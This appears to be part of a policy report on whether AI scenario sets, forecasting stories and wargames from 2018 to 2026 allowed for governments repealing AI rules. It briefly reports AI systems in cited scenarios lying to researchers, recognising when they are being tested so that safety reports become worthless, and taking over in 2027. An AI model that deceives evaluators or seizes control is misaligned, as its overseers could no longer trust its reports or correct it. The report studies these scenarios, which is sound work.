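Because the policy-off rule leaves out new policy, the British rules that existed in 2023 stay in place until 2030 in all five scenarios. An official who uses the scenarios to test a new idea will take those rules for granted. This is reasonable for testing additions to the rules, but it makes the scenarios useless for testing whether a plan could survive the loss of a British rule it depended on.

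### What a stress test would have missed

GO-Science suggested that officials take a policy through each scenario in turn and ask what would make it easier or harder to deliver, whether it would count as a success in 2030, and who would gain or lose. Suppose that in 2024 an official had planned for Britain to rely on safety reports that AI companies were obliged to give the US government. The official would have learned a good deal from the exercise:

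- In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the dangerous systems come from open source developers, who might not report to anyone.
- In AI "Wild West", some of the best models come from authoritarian states, outside American jurisdiction.
- In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the reports arrive but may be worthless, because the system might be able to tell when someone is testing it.
- In AI Disrupts the Workforce, relations between countries are so poor that Washington might not share the reports.

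The plan could fail in these four ways, and an official who prepared for all of them would have a better one. But none of them involves the US government no longer asking for the reports, so the official would never have to consider what Britain should do in that case, such as collecting its own.

The report includes a separate exercise on shocks that could have filled the gap. It has three types: policies that people expect to work but that fail, things that people expect to continue but that stop, and things that people don't expect but that happen. The withdrawal of a US order would fit the second type very well, but GO-Science's example was large technology companies losing their lead. Its example for the third type was that every country might come to support the industry's safety standards. Officials could have added a repeal themselves, but the exercise didn't suggest one.

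### The 2026 update

The new version came out on 15 June 2026. Its authors worked with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body. They kept the 2023 method, rewrote all the evidence and stories, and made job losses to AI a sixth critical uncertainty.

In the introduction, GO-Science also records the reversal, describing US policy as having moved from putting safety first to "a more 'growth-first' and unregulated approach", aimed at global leadership. It cites White House documents from 2023 and 2025. (President Trump signed another AI order two weeks before the update appeared, probably too late for GO-Science to use.) The evidence annex adds that international cooperation on AI is increasingly fragmented, and that only Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the statement from the 2025 AI summit.

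GO-Science reviewed the original five critical uncertainties and decided that they still captured the main ones, so it did not add the direction of regulation. Its new wording of the cooperation axis leaves less room for reversal than before. The low end used to include countries taking their regulations in different directions, but now covers rivalry, conflict and disrupted supply chains, with no mention of regulation. The high end still has countries agreeing on shared standards, so governance appears on the axis only as something that countries might build.

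GO-Science renamed the critical uncertainty "Safety" to "Security", explaining that it was responding to reviewers and wanted to make the context clearer. The new name also matched official vocabulary, since the British government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Most of the content remains, including evidence on whether systems do what their operators intend, whether people can control them and whether anyone understands how they work. Malicious use, previously under another heading, is now included. In 2023, bias shared a heading with alignment and was one of three areas where the report recommended action in any future. It now has no heading and is not among the key findings. The change resembles agenda drift, but no one repealed anything, and GO-Science still uses "Safety" in a few places.

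An annex compares the new scenarios with the old ones and explains the main changes to the scores:

- **Slow Burn**, based on AI Disappoints: access rises from 1 to 2, although the narrative gives it a 3, and adoption falls from 2 to 1.
- **Open Frontier**, based on AI "Wild West": capability falls from 3 to 1.
- **Transformation Economy**, based on AI Disrupts the Workforce: adoption rises from 3 to 5.
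- **Take-Off**, based on Advanced AI on a Knife Edge: safety falls from 4 to 1, and global cooperation from 2 to 1.
- **Augmented Growth** is new and replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI.

The list is incomplete. For example, it omits that Transformation Economy scores lower for capability than its predecessor, 3 instead of 4. GO-Science attributes the most striking change, the drop in safety from 4 to 1, to having merged two scenarios about dangerous AI, one of which already had a 1, rather than to the new US approach. It attributes the lower score for cooperation to the theme of an AI race. None of the explanations in the annex involves a government loosening its rules.

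### Whether anyone undoes a rule in the new stories

The new narratives replace the list of turning points with an outlook to 2040, which makes the path to 2030 even harder to follow. They give dates for a few events, such as a fall in AI share prices in 2028 and a jump in AI capabilities in 2029, but not for any government decision.

| 2026 scenario | Global cooperation | What happens to rules outside the UK | Code |
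|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Governments make more use of trade controls on chips and other inputs | Tightening |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Western rules have little hold over the leading Chinese systems | No direction given |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies set shared safety standards for the most capable systems | Tightening |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | The US government uses various powers to steer the leading companies | No direction given |
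| Take-Off | 1 | The US government restricts access to the best systems; safety loses priority | Tightening on access, disputed on safety |

No government clearly repeals or weakens an AI rule in any of the five scenarios. In Open Frontier, Western regulation matters less than it did because the market has moved to products that the rules don't cover. The rules are still in place, so by the test used here this is a law falling behind the technology rather than a rollback.

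In Augmented Growth, the EU and the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) agree on safety standards after a series of dangerous incidents. The US therefore moves from its growth-first approach to shared safety rules in about four years. This tightens regulation again after the shift that GO-Science describes in its introduction. The scenario gives no reason for the US change other than the incidents. Some countries are suspected of secretly breaking the standards, but none withdraws from them.

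Take-Off is the best candidate for a rollback. The US and China are in an arms race, "safety is deprioritised", and regulation has mostly not held back adoption. But the US government has far more control than it does now. It forms a partnership with the leading companies and gets the best systems first. Its Five Eyes allies get limited access months later, and the public waits longer still. Rules about who may use AI have become much stricter, while concern about what the AI might do has faded. It is impossible to tell whether any safety rule has been repealed, so whether this is a rollback is disputed. Like the 2023 set, the 2026 set therefore has one rollback in five scenarios on the generous count and none on the strict count.

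The policy-off rule is again inconsistent. GO-Science's statement of method excludes UK policy, but a list of limitations puts "government interventions" as a whole out of scope. The evidence annex also adds a new assumption that no regulation or other policy has prevented the events described in any of the scenarios. This makes repeal less relevant to the plots, because no rule has to be removed for those events to happen.

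Elsewhere in the same annex, however, existing laws are likely to hold back AI systems that could replace workers. A government intent on growth would then have an obvious motive to repeal those laws. GO-Science comes closest to this in the outlook for Augmented Growth, where the legal considerations that have kept people involved in most work "may no longer apply" to a growing range of jobs in the 2030s. GO-Science does not make clear whether a legislature changes the law or the law stops mattering.

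## Other scenario sets and dated storylines from 2018 to 2024

Like the British sets, the other scenarios from these years contain no clear case of a government repealing an AI rule. The sample is small, with three works and five storylines, and governance tightens in four of the five. In the fifth, governments create an international regulator by treaty that later becomes useless. This counts as a rollback only if a rollback doesn't have to be deliberate. A 2018 set on cybersecurity has a clearer case of governments retreating, but it is not in the sample because it is not mainly about AI.

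### The sample and its gaps

The sample started with seven well-known titles, followed by a search for scenario sets from European institutions, the OECD and the World Economic Forum. The inclusion tests set out earlier applied here too, but each code also had to be based on the original text, because a summary can easily omit a brief mention of a rule lapsing.

The three works that qualified are the Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, and *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (2022), which David Wood wrote for a contest under his blog name, dw2.

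Two of the seven titles are about other subjects. *Scenarios for 2040*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, summarises the five futures at the end of the 2021 edition of Global Trends, the US intelligence community's long-range outlook. Three questions shape these futures: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise. None of the questions is about AI regulation, and none of the five plots depends on it. One future, Separate Silos, does include a bigger reversal, the breakdown of globalisation. The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023) is about digital security.

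*The Big Nine* (2019), a book by the futurist Amy Webb, has three futures that run to 2069 and is uncoded here. In the best case, according to Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*, nine big technology companies put their users first. The interviewer in HuffPost's *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?* sorts the same futures by whether American companies triumph or China wins. Neither description shows what happens to any law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is also uncoded, which is a real gap because it came out late in the period, when there was more AI policy that could be reversed.

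The sample includes no set from a European institution or the OECD, although the EU was writing the most ambitious AI law of the time. The three works date from 2019 to 2022, before Biden's order and before the AI Act became law. Very little AI regulation existed then, so in most cases their authors could describe the loss of a rule only by first inventing it. Five storylines are far too few to show how often authors wrote about rollback, but they show some of the ways authors handled rules.

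### An international regulator that becomes useless

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, asked more than 300 experts in over 45 countries what scenarios about work and technology should consider. It drafted three scenarios, had more than 450 people review them, and took them to workshops in 20 countries to gather ideas for policy. The surveys were Real-Time Delphis, in which experts can see the group's answers online and revise their own. The scenarios cover AI alongside robotics, synthetic biology and other inventions, which the project groups together as "Next Tech". But AI and robots drive the worry about jobs in all three, so the set counts as mainly about AI.

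In each story a narrator describes the world of 2050. Out of a workforce of six billion, one billion people are unemployed or in transition in the first scenario, two billion in the second and one billion in the third. The Millennium Project gives precise figures for 2050 but seldom gives dates for laws, so the set mostly describes an end state. The narrators do look back often enough to show which way some of the rules moved.

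All three stories include the same fictional institution, the International Science and Technology Organization, or ISTO. It is an online system that collects research, forecasts and assessments of new technology and makes them widely available. The idea is that shared information can restrain people faster than international law can.

In the first scenario, *It's Complicated*, governments set up ISTO in the early 2030s as a compromise. One side wants much more aggressive regulation of dangerous technology. The other thinks regulators would always be working on obsolete technology and would drive research underground. ISTO is "self-policing", and most people prefer it to either extreme. Governments also put new taxes on robots and AI, which help pay for basic incomes.

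Nobody removes an AI rule in this story, so it is coded as tightening, though only just. An information service without powers rates at most 1 on the 0 to 4 scale, and a robot tax does little for safety. One sentence, "Streamlining regulations with eGovernment helped to speed business", sounds like loosening, but it doesn't mention AI and could simply mean that companies fill in their forms online.

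In the first scenario, disaster leads to surprisingly little regulation. Synthetic organisms escape from laboratories, and illegal ones become weapons that kill at least 25 million people over 20 years. The narrator blames the escapes on an "inability to regulate" the companies, but the response that gets the most attention is a huge new biosecurity industry.

In the third scenario, *If Humans Were Free*, students, engineers and politicians go to ISTO for advice. A campaign to stop research on artificial general intelligence fails, but it scares developers into cooperating on safety well enough "to avoid government and international regulations", which the narrator thinks would have been too slow. Safety regulation therefore doesn't change, but governments license and tax robots. The storyline counts as tightening because governments add these measures and remove none, though it would count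 as no change if taxes and licences were excluded.

The second scenario, *Political/Economic Turmoil*, is the exception. The passages that bear on its code are these:

| What happens | Direction |
|---|---|
| Governments draw up strategies for the new technologies, which are "ignored by the next set of leaders" | Disputed |
| After biotech accidents and AI failures in drone traffic control, experts draft treaties that give ISTO "some regulatory power" | Tightening |
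| The UN Security Council authorises intervention to end some research on genetic modification, nanoweapons and particle physics | Tightening, though not on AI |
| ISTO's systems become a theatre of cyber warfare, "could not be trusted and hence became useless" | Disputed |
| AI developers are so many and so fast that "few safeguards were put in place" | None, because it describes a level |

ISTO's failure can reasonably be counted as a rollback, because a regulator that has become useless is weaker than it was. Unlike the invented institute in Norland, ISTO clearly had something to lose, since it had treaties behind it and worked alongside the Security Council. But it is also reasonable not to count it, because hackers and spies ruined ISTO, and no government repealed a treaty, left the organisation or cut its powers. Its legal position in 2050 may be the same as when it opened. It is also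 unclear how much ISTO ever did about AI, since the interventions the narrator lists are all in other fields.

The first reading fits the definition better, but the storyline should still count as disputed. For this set, it refutes the charge that authors never let governance get weaker, but not the charge that they never let a government undo its own rules.

The line about leaders ignoring their predecessors' strategies is arguably more interesting than the failure of ISTO, because here a change of leadership causes the loss. The narrator blames the lack of "strategic continuity" for the slow progress on unemployment and technology. A strategy is much looser than a rule, and the narrator gives no country or date. Still, a planner who took the line seriously in 2019 would have asked which AI policies could survive an election.

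The scenarios describe specific reversals in other fields. In the first scenario, recessions force some governments to cut basic incomes for several years. In the second, the trend towards democracy has "clearly reversed", and many countries have welcomed martial law and suspended civil rights.

Very little of this reached the recommendations. The workshops and expert panels produced 94 actions, and the Millennium Project lists the five that experts rated most effective in each of five categories. Nearly all of these 25 involve creating, studying or teaching something. The one that comes closest to protecting an institution from the next government is a proposal for a national agency, independent "as much as possible", to assess future technology.

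### Governments that give up control of the internet

The cybersecurity set from 2018 contains a more deliberate retreat. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the research organisation CNA wrote its four scenarios about the year 2025. *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025) summarises them and judges how well they did.

In the scenario "Barlow's revenge", catastrophic security failures split the world between two ways of running the internet. Some governments have "ceded control to large tech firms", while others adopt digital nationalism and openly use the internet as an instrument of state power. The name refers to John Perry Barlow, a writer who thought governments should stay out of cyberspace.

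Countries that "ceded" control count as reversing regulation, because a government can only cede control it already has. Those that choose digital nationalism count as tightening it. This classification is tentative because the subject is the internet in general, no particular law disappears, and the wording comes from a summary written in 2025, with knowledge of what had happened since.

"Barlow's revenge" is still useful because its disaster doesn't lead every government to regulate more. The same shock pushes governments in opposite directions. It discredits some of them as protectors of the internet, and control passes to companies.

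"Quantum leap", another scenario in the set, comes close to being a second reversal. Countries try and fail to establish a global regime against the spread of quantum computers. Their efforts slow competitors but stop few of them, so the major powers consider sharing the technology with allies instead of containing it. Sharing it would have relaxed whatever controls had slowed the competitors. In the summary they only consider it, which leaves the failed proposal for a global regime, so the scenario's code is "standing still".

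"Trust us" is the scenario with the most AI, but it has the least to do with regulation. Companies hand their security to SafetyNet, an AI system that detects intrusions and repairs weaknesses as it finds them. People then choose between a secure network that monitors them closely and an older internet that is more private but less safe. Governments have no role in the scenario's summary.

Merrill and Weber said the scenarios were right that states would treat chips, AI and quantum research as strategic assets and control their export. They listed ransomware among the set's failures, and called that failure "ironic and unacceptable" for a group of cybersecurity experts. They wrote in May 2025, four months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but did not discuss whether any government had given up control as in "Barlow's revenge". They came closest when they admitted that they had underestimated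 how far governments and companies would merge their work.

### Rules that tighten after a disaster

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced technology, held a contest for hopeful but plausible stories about AI. Its *Worldbuilding competition* drew 144 teams from 44 countries, competing for up to $100,000 in prizes. The rules specified that the year is 2045, artificial general intelligence has existed for at least five years, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future is "looking bright".

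These are therefore normative stories, but the rules didn't forbid a rollback along the way. They asked for a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events for each year, or at least 48 in total, which left plenty of room for one government to repeal a regulation and a later one to restore it.

The entry by dw2 fills all 24 years. These are the events closest to AI rules and international security commitments:

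- **2023:** fake news spread by a new kind of AI sets off riots in which more than 10,000 people die. Interest grows in the "Singularity Principles", a set of proposals for steering powerful technologies.
- **2024:** terrorists release an engineered virus, and Iran and Israel fight a cyber war. Countries make commitments to stop such things from happening again.
- **2028:** a destructive cyber battle breaks out over Taiwan, and countries commit themselves "more seriously than before".
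- **2032:** a group of democracies, the D40, sets up a monitoring system to reduce existential risks.
- **2034:** the group, now the D90, agrees to "vigorously impose" the Singularity Principles so that nobody creates a dangerous general intelligence by accident.

Regulation tightens over the course of the storyline. Governments respond to each of the disasters in 2024 and 2028 with a commitment, and by 2034 the proposals that attracted interest after the riots have become rules. Democracy also spreads, with the share of people living in full democracies rising from 6.4 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent in 2027, 35.7 per cent in 2032 and 100 per cent in 2041. Even Britain's real-life departure from the EU is reversed in 2029.

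There is a partial exception to this pattern. The 2024 commitments were supposed to prevent another cyber war, but one happens four years later, so somebody presumably broke a commitment. Breaking a commitment is different from withdrawing it, though, and in the timeline the breach leads directly to a firmer one.

The timeline contains no new AI rules after 2034. In 2038 the general intelligence improves itself so much that it is "far beyond the comprehension of human observers". By 2039 it has set up training sessions that every citizen over the age of ten attends for at least seven hours a day, 72 days a year. dw2 doesn't specify whether the Singularity Principles still apply at that point or whether people have relaxed them to let the system improve itself, and this omission isn't evidence that they were repealed.

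The contest organisers also asked entrants how their world had kept general intelligence "safe and controlled", which assumed that it had. In *Timeline to 2045*, dw2 (2022) credited a global safety project built around the Singularity Principles, which first appeared in a book in 2021.

One entry can't represent all 144 in the contest. A team of seven academics won second place with a quite different world, "Core Central". *Imagine a World*, a Future of Life Institute podcast about the contest, describes that world's governance model as a single centralised AI system for the whole planet. Coding the 20 finalists for reversals would be a much better test. If all of them filled in every year, they would supply at least 960 dated events, written by people who were free to include a reversal.

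### Rules that never catch up

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021 for a workshop on writing detailed stories about AI. Its year-by-year form makes it the most useful of the three works for seeing whether regulation tightens or loosens over time, and the absence of a rollback is stronger evidence of what he expected than it would be in a contest entry.

| Year | What governments do about AI | Direction |
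|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nothing mentioned | None |
| 2023 | Nothing mentioned | None |
| 2024 | The US and China are in "a full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs | Tightening |
| 2025 | Nothing mentioned | None |
| 2026 | Various countries have regulations against AI propaganda, often poorly enforced | Tightening |

The US tightens regulation through chip controls, and unnamed countries tighten it by regulating propaganda. The technology improves faster than governments respond, but nobody weakens a rule.

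In Kokotajlo's scenario, warning signs in 2025 draw no political reaction and lead to no new law. Researchers set traps for AI systems and find that in certain situations some of them lie to people or press buttons marked "kill all humans". The press covers this, but other researchers can contrive situations in which the systems behave well, so people find evidence for whatever they already believed, and the findings "don't actually shock people". In the contest timeline, by contrast, an AI disaster eventually leads to strict international rules.

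Companies set the strictest rules in the story. Neural networks scan posts for hate speech and other forbidden content, and "more things keep getting added to the list". These private rules only grow, but they aren't AI governance in the sense used here. The only talk of relaxing anything comes in the quarrel over online censorship, where one side argues that Russia gets in whenever "we relax our guard", but this is a slogan about vigilance and no rule changes.

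Technology executives in the story try to prevent new regulation, but nobody campaigns to repeal an existing rule. The executives try to stop their chatbots from making remarks that could encourage higher taxes or "more burdensome regulation". Many of their own employees oppose them, and the executives win some of these fights and lose others.

In Kokotajlo's story, the US and many other Western governments are "gears-locked" by 2026, because AI propaganda has shaped the politicians too. Such gridlock protects old rules as well as blocking new ones, at least where a legislature has to act. It does much less to protect a rule that a president can revoke alone. The story contains no such rule, and Biden signed his executive order on AI more than two years after Kokotajlo posted the story.

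Kokotajlo also removed the most obvious occasion for a reversal, apparently without thinking about it. In a paragraph about propaganda, he mentions in passing that political campaigns use AI persuasion heavily before "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris was Biden's vice-president, so the same party keeps the White House and no new president arrives with a reason to undo the last one's work. A guess about one election can decide the direction of policy in a scenario for years.

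The absence of a rollback is still only weak evidence about what Kokotajlo thought possible, because the story includes just two changes in government rules across five years. It also stops early. Kokotajlo later explained that in his unfinished draft AI takes over in 2027, after which it would hardly matter whether a government kept its reporting requirements.

### Strong and weak rules in separate stories

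In the Millennium Project's three scenarios, ISTO is imperfect but accepted in one, admired in another, and useless in the remaining one. Only the second scenario shows countries coming to depend on ISTO and then finding that they can't rely on it. In the other two, ISTO never loses anything it had. A planner who sees this range of conditions could still easily conclude that the set has covered weak governance.

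Judging by its reviews, *The Big Nine* seems to have a similar arrangement, with companies behaving well in one future and badly in another. "Barlow's revenge" is unusual because it has two systems existing at the same time in one story and includes the event that made them diverge. A plan for moving data between countries would have to deal with both systems, including the possibility that a government stops enforcing a rule and leaves the matter to companies.

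### The codes

None of the five storylines in the sample contains a clear rollback of regulation, but one contains a disputed rollback. That storyline comes from the only explorative set among the three works. *What 2026 looks like* is predictive, and the timeline by dw2 is normative. The format of all three works allowed a government to repeal a rule. The cybersecurity scenarios are in the table only for comparison and are not counted in the total.

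| Work | Written | Horizon | Story | What governance does | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Millennium Project | 2019 | 2050 | It's Complicated | Governments set up ISTO and tax robots and AI | Tightening |
| The Millennium Project | 2019 | 2050 | Political/Economic Turmoil | Treaties give ISTO powers, then cyber warfare makes it useless | Disputed rollback |
| The Millennium Project | 2019 | 2050 | If Humans Were Free | Governments license and tax robots; voluntary cooperation replaces safety law | Tightening (standing still on safety) |
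| Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like* | 2021 | 2026 | Single path | Chip controls, then patchy rules on propaganda | Tightening |
| dw2 | 2022 | 2045 | Single path | Disasters lead to commitments, then to binding rules on general intelligence | Tightening |
| Outside the sample: cybersecurity set, from Merrill and Weber | 2018 | 2025 | Barlow's revenge | Some governments cede control to companies, others take more | Reversing in some countries, tightening in others |
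| Same set | 2018 | 2025 | Quantum leap | A non-proliferation regime fails to form | Standing still |
| Same set | 2018 | 2025 | The new wiggle room | People use several digital identities to regain flexibility | No direction given |
| Same set | 2018 | 2025 | Trust us | Companies hand their security to an AI system | No direction given |

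## Exercises that left room for rules to be undone

Role-play games left much more room for rollback than written scenarios did, because the players decide what happens during play. In the best documented one, Intelligence Rising, agreements between the United States and other countries tended to suffer when a Republican president succeeded a Democrat. Its organisers published this finding in October 2024, the month before the election that returned Trump to office. But we found no exercise from before 2025 in which a government repeals a specific AI rule of its own.

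### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began the game in 2017 as an unstructured role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose roles such as president, general, technology executive or campaigner. A game usually covered 4 to 16 years, in four to eight turns of one or two years each.

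Players tried actions such as regulating AI, taxing or breaking up technology companies, and lobbying governments. International agreements on AI also came up. Avin and colleagues did not mention anyone repealing a rule or leaving an agreement, although they described only a selection of what happened. They asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, and said that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had a 10 per cent chance of happening. This allows unlikely events into the story, whereas experts who vote on written scenarios can remove them.

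The designers added more structure in 2019. There are now usually four teams, two playing governments (the US and China) and two playing technology companies, and according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours. Each turn works roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it words itself, and divides its research capacity between AI projects. It can keep its choices secret.
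3. The facilitator, who acts as referee, works out the results of everyone's actions at once. This depends on the facilitator's judgement, on each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often on dice.
4. The facilitator describes how the world has changed, and the next turn begins.

Because players word their own policy actions, a government team can repeal a rule or leave a treaty as well as adopt or join one. Repeal uses up one of the team's two actions, so players probably won't attempt it unless the rule hinders them. The facilitator can also make an action harder. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, it may have to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. A facilitator could reasonably add a similar check for repealing a law, but not for revoking an executive order.

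The game also has a US election every two turns, or four years. Dice decide the winner, with adjustments for factors such as the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference. This makes changes of administration a regular part of the game. Kokotajlo's story, by contrast, mentions the 2024 election only in passing.

### Reversals in play

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three main facilitators each listed the patterns they had noticed, and a colleague helped them group the lists. The journal *Futures* published the study under the same title in February 2025, with the same findings on elections and broken agreements.

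Several of the patterns sound like a retreat from regulation, but they get different codes:

| What the facilitators reported | Code |
|---|---|
| After a swing from a Democratic to a Republican president, the US often abandons its earlier strategy, and other states can't rely on its agreements | Rollback of international commitments, on the natural reading |
| US decisions about how much freedom to give AI companies follow party lines and can change abruptly after an election | Disputed, because the direction is unclear |
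| US companies want something in return for working with the government, such as a favourable regulatory environment | Disputed, because this could mean repealing rules or just not adding any |
| Governments act strongly on AI safety early on, then turn to other goals | Agenda drift |
| A party to an AI treaty secretly breaks it | Breach, not rollback |

The finding about elections is the best evidence that reversals occurred during the exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described these swings as "usually very disruptive to trust and agreements" and thought they tended to end badly for the world. A new president who drops the previous strategy and disrupts its agreements seems to have undone at least some commitments. A strict coder could still object that the facilitators did not name a treaty that the US left, and that an agreement can be unreliable while still in force.

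The evidence on domestic rules is weaker. The facilitators observed that elections had a significant effect on US AI legislation. That effect could include repeal, so domestic rules could be undone in the game, but the facilitators gave no clear example of one president signing a law and the next removing it.

Players don't always use the options they have. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team ever delayed, although many players knew about the risks.

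In the few games where governments agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, at least one party with a lot of research capacity usually cheated in secret. The facilitator could ask each party in private whether it would comply, which may have given players the idea of cheating. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. It could ruin a plan that relied on the treaty, but the cheating party had not withdrawn, because it wanted everyone else to believe that the treaty still held.

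Gruetzemacher and colleagues also excluded every game that used the "Policy Tree", which the designers added in 2023 and based on newer research into how to govern frontier AI. Those games were the most likely to contain detailed AI rules. A team can repeal only what it or an earlier government has adopted, so those games might be a better place to look for a domestic rollback.

### What a reversal in a game is worth

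Intelligence Rising allowed repeal because it allowed almost any action, so its designers did not have to foresee repeal to make it possible. Its outcomes were not predictions. One early game, for example, ended in 2035 with China preparing to build a small city on Mars. The designers deserve more credit for the elections, because they chose them as a specific cause of reversal and made sure they would keep coming up.

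What happened after an election still depended on who was playing. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK and 7 in the US, and 8 were fully remote. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and many came from circles interested in its risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players were not good at switching between presidents of different parties. Portrayals of a new Republican president also varied widely. The facilitators thought this reflected how uncertain the real outcome was, but some players may also have had little idea how such a president would behave.

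The reported pattern also covers only a change from a Democratic president to a Republican one, so it is hard to tell whether agreements suffered because the new president was a Republican or because any new president might have dropped a predecessor's plans. The difference matters to planners because the second explanation also applies to rules that a Republican president leaves to a Democrat.

Facilitators also have a lot of influence. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Another moderator might have decided that it made little difference. In a homemade version, *AGI development role-playing game*, the organisers take a few minutes between rounds to write new scenarios and can add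 imaginary events, so they could introduce a repeal that no player had asked for.

The three facilitators of the 43 games had helped design the game and wrote the study with one colleague. They acknowledged that they might have pushed the stories in particular directions, and that they regularly swapped lessons, so their impressions were not independent. Some of their findings were also partly built into the game. For example, they reported that governments usually fell behind, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

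Still, there is some reason to take reversals in role-play games seriously. Avin and colleagues cited research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices did very badly when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position, but groups that acted out the roles together came much closer to the real decisions. It is less clear that this advantage would hold for a game that simulates years into the future and includes technology that does not exist yet.

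The dice help decide who wins each election, so the game is a little like an experiment in which chance assigns the president's party. Someone with full records could count the agreements dropped in the turns after a change of party and compare that with the number dropped after a re-election. But the facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the published finding is hardly more precise than "usually".

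### The search for a repealed AI rule

Most of the other games were about using AI, with little about regulating it. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, ran one from August 2023 to November 2024, a period that included Biden's order and Trump's re-election. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas write in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* that the players had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension grew between the US and China over Taiwan. *REAIM War Game*, which two Dutch ministries commissioned, has students lead fictional countries, companies and armed groups to learn what AI can and can't do in war.

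Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* game left more room for politics. On 3 December 2024, thirty students and staff played it for three hours, in five teams representing major powers and technology companies. The teams negotiated over the future of AI while an environmental activist pressed them to develop it sustainably. Teams that negotiate can also go back on a deal, so the format allows for rollback, but this is much less than a story that depicts repeal.

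The exercises that came closest to the real cause of the US reversal were not about AI. In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran five exercises in which an authoritarian candidate had won the presidency. Players tested whether democratic institutions could withstand the new president's actions. A forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, cited these exercises as a model and called for similar ones about advanced AI. Someone could have combined the two ideas in an exercise about what a new president would do to existing AI rules.

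The designer of an exercise in the summer of 2024 could have taken the idea of repeal from a campaign document. MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order* notes that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. By November 2024, Trump had been promising to revoke it for nearly a year, according to The Washington Times (2024).

A web search for AI exercises that featured a repeal or a change of administration found only news of the real repeal. A broader search for games about artificial general intelligence found the ones described here, including Intelligence Rising with its elections. Two searches are only weak evidence that nobody ran such an exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also note that much of what is known about wargames is "siloed away" in military universities and think tanks. A ministry that rehearsed the loss of the US order in 2024 would have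 had little reason to publish the results and might have had good diplomatic reasons not to.

Newer exercises don't necessarily leave more room for rollback. By October 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, had run 52 two-hour sessions on nine crises involving artificial general intelligence, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on sessions in which players form a mock National Security Council committee and recommend a US response to one crisis. The players can recommend dropping a rule, but in a single meeting they have little chance to adopt one, rely on it and then lose it. By contrast, the background reading for the Council on Foreign Relations' classroom simulation *Regulating AI* now includes Trump's revocation, so students start from a world in which a rollback has already happened.

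### Putting a reversal into a written scenario

Written scenarios can ensure that repeal is considered if their writers choose the right variables, whereas players in a game may never think of it. The AI Clarity programme at Convergence Analysis encouraged researchers to build scenarios from "strategic parameters", a term it took from Matthijs Maas. These are features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem advanced AI poses for governance, and so which policies might work. Examples are how soon very powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

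Convergence Analysis shows how to combine three timelines with three levels of technical difficulty to get nine scenarios. In one, artificial general intelligence is about five years away and safety is hard. A policy can also be a parameter, but it has only one value in each scenario, so no scenario can include its reversal.

There is an easy way around this, which is to include the same policy at two dates. Suppose that a planner asks whether international safety standards exist in 2027 and again in 2030:

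| Standards in 2027 | Standards in 2030 | Direction between the two dates |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Standing still |
| No | Yes | Tightening |
| Yes | Yes | Standing still |
| Yes | No | Reversing |

Adding these to the nine scenarios would make 36, of which nine would include a rollback. There would be four parameters in total, and Convergence Analysis thinks people can usually reason through a strategy directly with up to about four to six, depending on how many values each has. The planner would have to consider repeal even if every expert involved thought it unlikely. But like an open-ended game, the method doesn't show how likely repeal is, because nine out of 36 is only a count of combinations.

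Another approach that Convergence Analysis reviews would allow for a reversal. Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram linking 26 parameters that affect the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future. Researchers can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter, so they could represent its repeal by changing the parameter back. This would show how much losing a rule mattered, but not who might repeal it or when.

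Convergence Analysis comes closest to the problem of repeal when it discusses "theories of victory", which are accounts of how the world might avoid such a catastrophe. It wants these to be sustainable, because a small risk that never goes away adds up. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century. The same arithmetic works for a safety rule. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government will repeal it, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it will be gone within ten years:

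1 – 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With a constant rate, the risk of reversal is the same every year, but an executive order is most at risk when a new president takes office. A game with an election every four years represents that risk better.

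## Why authors left reversal out, and whether they had good reason

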